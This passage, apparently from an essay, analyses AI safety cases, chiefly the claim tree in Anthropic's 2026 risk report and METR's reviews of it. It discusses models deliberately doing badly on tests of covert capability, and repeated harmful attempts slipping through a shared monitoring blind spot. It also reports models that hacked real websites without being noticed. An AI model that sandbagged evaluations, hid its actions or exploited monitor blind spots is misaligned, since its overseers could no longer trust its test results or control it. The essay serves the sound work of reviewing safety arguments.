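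A reviewer can also check the ratings without knowing anything about AI. Anthropic argues from its claims that the risk from the eight pathways is "very low", then raises the rating to "low" because of increased uncertainty. Mowshowitz notices that the overall rating could not have been "very low", because the total includes the risk in Claim 8, which Anthropic rates as "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts.

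### One claim under most of the others

Claim 1, which does not appear in the table, is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks that Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. Several of the other claims depend on this one, although the numbered list puts all eight at the same level. For example, one reason to think pervasive misalignment is unlikely is that Anthropic has not seen any in earlier models, but this is a good reason only if those models could not have hidden it.

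Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. A diagram would need cross-links from Claim 1 to each claim that uses it, and these links matter when estimates are multiplied. Suppose Anthropic puts the likelihood of pervasive misalignment at 1% and the share of harm not prevented at 30%, which gives a product of 0.3%. If the models turn out to be able to act covertly, both estimates were too optimistic. With 10% and 90% instead, the product is 9%, which is thirty times higher, though someone who looked at each figure separately would see only a tenfold and a threefold increase.

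According to Mowshowitz's summary, the evidence for Claim 1 is that the models did badly when testers examined skills such as reasoning without writing the reasoning down and disguising their actions. The difficulty is that a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise the test and do badly deliberately. Suppose a model without such capabilities has a 95% chance of doing badly, and one that has them has an 80% chance. The measure of evidential weight from Kemeny and Oppenheim then gives

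(0.95 − 0.80) ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.09

which is close to nothing. If the second figure were only 10%, the weight would be 0.81. The same test results are therefore strong or nearly worthless evidence, depending on how well a covert model can fake them, and that is what the tests were supposed to find out. Anthropic lists the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than it believes among the limitations of its assessment. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but will become less true over time.

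Claim 5 contains a chain of reasoning that is easier to examine. For most threats from models used inside Anthropic, the argument is that a model trying to cause catastrophic harm would make many attempts, many of these would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, and Anthropic would detect at least one and then prevent the harm.

The chance of an alarm depends mostly on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 15% chance of being noticed and the chances are independent, 20 attempts have a 96% chance of producing at least one alarm. But if all 20 go through the same blind spot, the chances are not independent, and they might be no easier to notice than a single attempt.

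Some evidence counts against the chain. Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after the events at OpenAI. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its automatic filters for chemical and biological dangers. Neither was an attempt at the kind of catastrophe in Claim 5, but that claim depends on Anthropic noticing at least one of many incidents, and here it missed a great many for some time.

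### Accepting the conclusion and rejecting the reasons

In October 2026, METR published a review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of this part of Anthropic's report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

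In simplified form, there are two arguments here with the same conclusion:

misalignment unlikely AND safeguards catch most of the rest IMPLIES risk low

models not capable enough to cause a catastrophe IMPLIES risk low

In Anthropic's tree, Claim 1 and a subclaim of Claim 4 are both about things the models can't do. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises the subclaim as the view that causing a catastrophe would require getting many things right and that current models aren't good enough. METR accepted the top claim largely because of such limits on the models' capabilities, but doubted the branches about alignment and safeguards.

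The reasons why the risk is low matter as soon as there is a new model. If alignment training and safeguards kept the risk low, they might continue to do so for a somewhat more capable model. But if the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough, each increase in capability weakens the case, and the developer can't carry the old conclusion over. A manager who heard only that METR had agreed with Anthropic could easily assume that the safeguards had passed review.

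The tree made this kind of answer possible. A reviewer could have agreed or disagreed with a single overall rating, but would have had to reconstruct Anthropic's reasoning before objecting to part of it. Because the claims are numbered, Anthropic can also see which ones need better evidence before the next report.

The review had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues described it as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether the evidence described there was sufficient, but not whether the descriptions were accurate. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence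 suggested. A member of the public who followed the same tree of claims would therefore have judged the safeguards branch more favorably than METR did.

METR reached a similarly divided conclusion about the danger that AI will speed up AI research too much. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with extensive access to private data, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. According to Ai.rud.is, Anthropic was less sure of its own rating here than before, since models now score too well on its best task-based tests for the results to show much. The evidence for claims that models lack a capability was therefore dwindling in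 this section too.

### Should AI safety cases copy the older ones?

Feakins and colleagues, who work at York, think most writing on AI safety cases has borrowed the name and left the method behind. They point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by their record in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. If the researchers don't also adopt the techniques those industries use, the record gives no reason to expect safety cases to work for AI. (After the Nimrod, one might add that the record was mixed to begin with.)

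Their main objection is that AI safety cases usually begin when the model is finished. The developer tests it, finds nothing alarming and argues that it is safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. Engineers test engines by firing birds into them, but an engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design. They want a safety case to start with a hazard assessment before training, record how developers changed the training to address the hazards, and continue until the model is retired.

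Meeting this objection means adding claims to the tree about why the developer chose one training method over another. The inability template has no place for such claims because it takes the trained model as given. OpenAI's guidelines partly meet the objection because they apply before and during training. But the comparison with engines is not quite fair, because an engineer can calculate how a thicker blade will behave when a bird hits it, while nobody can yet calculate how a change in training data will affect a model's behaviour. AI developers therefore have to rely more on testing the result.

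Feakins and colleagues also object to dividing the work into separate cases, such as a "pretraining safety case" for the first stage of training, because the stages affect one another. The stages do interact, but engineers have long divided large cases between teams. Bishop and Bloomfield's subsidiary cases and GSN's modules both depend on stating exactly what one part needs from another. A separate pretraining case would be harmless if the later cases listed everything in it that they relied on, though that list may be very hard to write for an AI model.

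Some people doubt that AI developers should write safety cases at all. Feakins and colleagues respond to Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They say that a proper safety case consists largely of gathering evidence about risks throughout development, and that Greenblatt's complaint applies only to cases written to approve a decision already made. This doesn't fully answer the worry about confirmation bias. But evidence without an argument also has a problem, as OpenAI's three headings show.

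In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach to York's and try to build something new for AI. They sort claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven, then combine them into reusable templates. For example, a claim can be about what a system can do, and evidence can be empirical, formal or based on expert opinion.

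Sorting evidence by type may organize it without showing which claims it supports. Lee and colleagues reduce this problem by describing their categories as overlapping ways of looking at a safety case. The templates then connect particular claims to particular evidence. But a template can only show what kind of evidence belongs under a claim. Whoever fills it in still has to explain why a particular result is enough.

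One of their templates is for systems with no agreed right answers to test against. In it, the developer argues that the AI is no worse than whatever it replaces. Lee and colleagues apply their method to a system that helps a government evaluate bids for contracts. Suppose human assessors have been scoring small companies unfairly low. An AI that copies their decisions would be no worse than the assessors, and just as unfair. The comparison supports "The AI adds no unfairness" but not "The AI is fair", so the author has to be careful about which claim goes at the top of the tree.

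### Models that nobody designed in parts

Lee and colleagues argue that classical safety cases are poorly suited to modern AI. Engineers design an aircraft's control system to a specification, so they can divide a claim about it into claims about sensors, processors and valves. Developers train an AI model on huge amounts of data and find out afterwards what it can do. Its behaviour can change with the wording of a request or with further training. If a company builds a product on someone else's model, that model may change without notice, leaving the company with test results for an earlier version.

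Dividing by component therefore fails at the model, because nobody knows how to state and support a claim about one part of a neural network, such as "Layer 12 is safe". Dividing by hazard works a little better, because people can at least name the harms they fear, but every branch involves the same model. In the control system, two hazards might share a power supply, and an engineer could remove that shared dependence by adding a second supply. The ability to act covertly would help a model along most of Anthropic's eight pathways, and developers can't separate those pathways by using a different model for each.

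These are good objections to particular ways of dividing a claim, but they don't rule out a useful hierarchy for AI. Anthropic's table divides the risk without any knowledge of the model's parts, and its rows are exhaustive by definition. Dividing the risk this way leaves the claims underneath broad. "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" has a clear place in the argument, but no test bears on it as directly as a fault tree bears on the probability of H2. The uncertainty is concentrated in a few such claims near the bottom, where reviewers can find it but developers can't easily reduce it.

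Claims about the equipment around a model can be arranged in a hierarchy in the ordinary way, because people designed the sandboxes, alarms and stop mechanisms and can test each part. OpenAI can measure whether its central system stops a job within 35 seconds, and can break that claim down into claims about the network and the software. But METR gave less weight to safeguards than to the limits of the models' abilities, so the conclusion does not yet depend mainly on the branches that developers know best how to build.
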